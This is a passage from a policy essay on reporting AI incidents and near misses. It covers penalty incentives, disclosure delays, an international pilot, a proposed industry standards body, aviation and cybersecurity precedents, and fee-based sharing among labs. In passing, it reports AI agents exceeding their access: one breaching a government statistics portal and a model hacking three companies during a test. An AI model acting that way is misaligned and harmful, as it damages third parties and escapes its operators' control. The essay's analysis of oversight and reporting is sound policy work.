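- make developers plan and carry out fixes, and ensure that the lessons reach the whole industry.

These changes would close most of the gaps that the break-in exposed. The safe harbor may be the most urgent, because California sued OpenAI over the break-in even though the state's reporting rules didn't require the company to report it. The suit, filed on November 16, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

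### What a legal duty can't do alone

A law can require labs to share safety data, but each lab still decides what to look for and what to disclose. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A lab that would lose $5 million by reporting an incident therefore saves money by not reporting it, even if the state is certain to find out, unless the damage to its reputation costs it at least another $4 million.

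Deadlines that start at discovery also give labs no reason to search for incidents. Anthropic didn't find the false murder tip until late September, so such a deadline wouldn't have started until most of the delay had passed.

Labs can also be slow to disclose incidents they know about. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to acknowledge that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and only did so when a newspaper asked.

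Finally, a report to a regulator doesn't automatically reach other developers. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting, which sends information one way to an authority, from information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions. It also warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. For example, if pooling a near miss started a 15-day legal deadline for reporting it, a cautious lawyer would advise against pooling it.

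### An international pilot and an industry standards body

Two plans from autumn 2026 could widen reporting beyond what the law requires. In October, Singapore's prime minister proposed a pilot in which interested countries would agree on common categories of incident and what to report about each, then test secure ways to exchange the information. AsiaOne reports that he wanted to include serious failures and near misses that users encounter, even when existing rules don't cover them. Users' reports would help check whether developers' records were complete.

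The other plan is an industry body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the companies based it on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. The labs first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration.

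The body could do some of the jobs a payment scheme needs, such as defining what counts as one record and choosing inspectors. But FINRA works largely because brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. The AI companies haven't set out any enforcement powers for their version, and without such powers a lab that disliked a ruling could leave.

### Evidence from aviation and cybersecurity

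Aviation is the usual model for learning from near misses. In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. NASA began running the system in 1976, after pilots proved reluctant to report their mistakes to the regulator, and now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

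That figure shows that people will use such a system, but not how many would have reported without the protection. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, kept their reports confidential and protected them from punishment if they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because the law made these changes together, nobody can say how much of the increase came from the protection and how much from the duty to report.

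The comparison with AI developers is imperfect. A controller mainly fears losing a job or license, and a government can remove that fear by promising not to punish controllers who report. Developers also fear helping their rivals, which such a promise doesn't address.

Experience with cybersecurity, where the participants are companies, is less encouraging. The Department of Homeland Security runs a free exchange under the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. In 2018, only six organizations outside the federal government were contributing to the exchange, although many more received its data. The department's inspector general later found that the amount of information shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. The legal protection was in force throughout and may be necessary, but it didn't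 stop most members from receiving more data than they contributed.

Comparable before-and-after figures do not seem to exist for the centers that industries run for themselves, where members know one another and may trust one another more.

The protection is also insecure. The 2015 law lapsed for a time in 2025, and Congress has extended it only to December 11, 2026, according to Jeong (2026) in iNews24. A presidential memo would add to the protection by directing agencies to find ways to limit liability for voluntary reports, including reports of incidents that companies have no duty to disclose. Agencies have 12 months to act (Stan, 2026).

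The memo may not help AI developers much. The task force earlier recommended protection for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). It is unclear whether that protection would extend to a developer whose own model carried out the attack.

### Where balanced payments could add to a legal duty

Near misses are the best place to combine legal duties with payments. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. The law could require labs to report serious incidents, while labs paid one another a fixed fee for each report of a near miss below the threshold. A regulator would have trouble listing every kind of near miss in advance,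 but labs could judge whether the fee made sharing worthwhile.

The fee could tempt labs to mislabel incidents. Suppose that reporting an incident to the regulator costs a lab 5, and the pool pays it 6 for a near miss. The lab then gains 11 by passing off an incident as a near miss. If the pool paid 6 for incidents too, the gain would fall back to 5, the avoided cost of reporting to the regulator. The safe harbor could also exclude any record that the lab deliberately mislabeled.

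A more ambitious law could require labs to join a payment scheme rather than to share everything. In the two-lab example, requiring the payments from the 1979 mechanism would give the labs an average total gain of 6, compared with 4 if the law made them pool their data every time.

Whether a duty to share everything is better than the 1979 payments depends on how much the public gains from pooling. If each pool were worth more than 6 to people outside the labs, the public would lose more than the labs saved in the cases that the payments leave unpooled, and the duty would be better.
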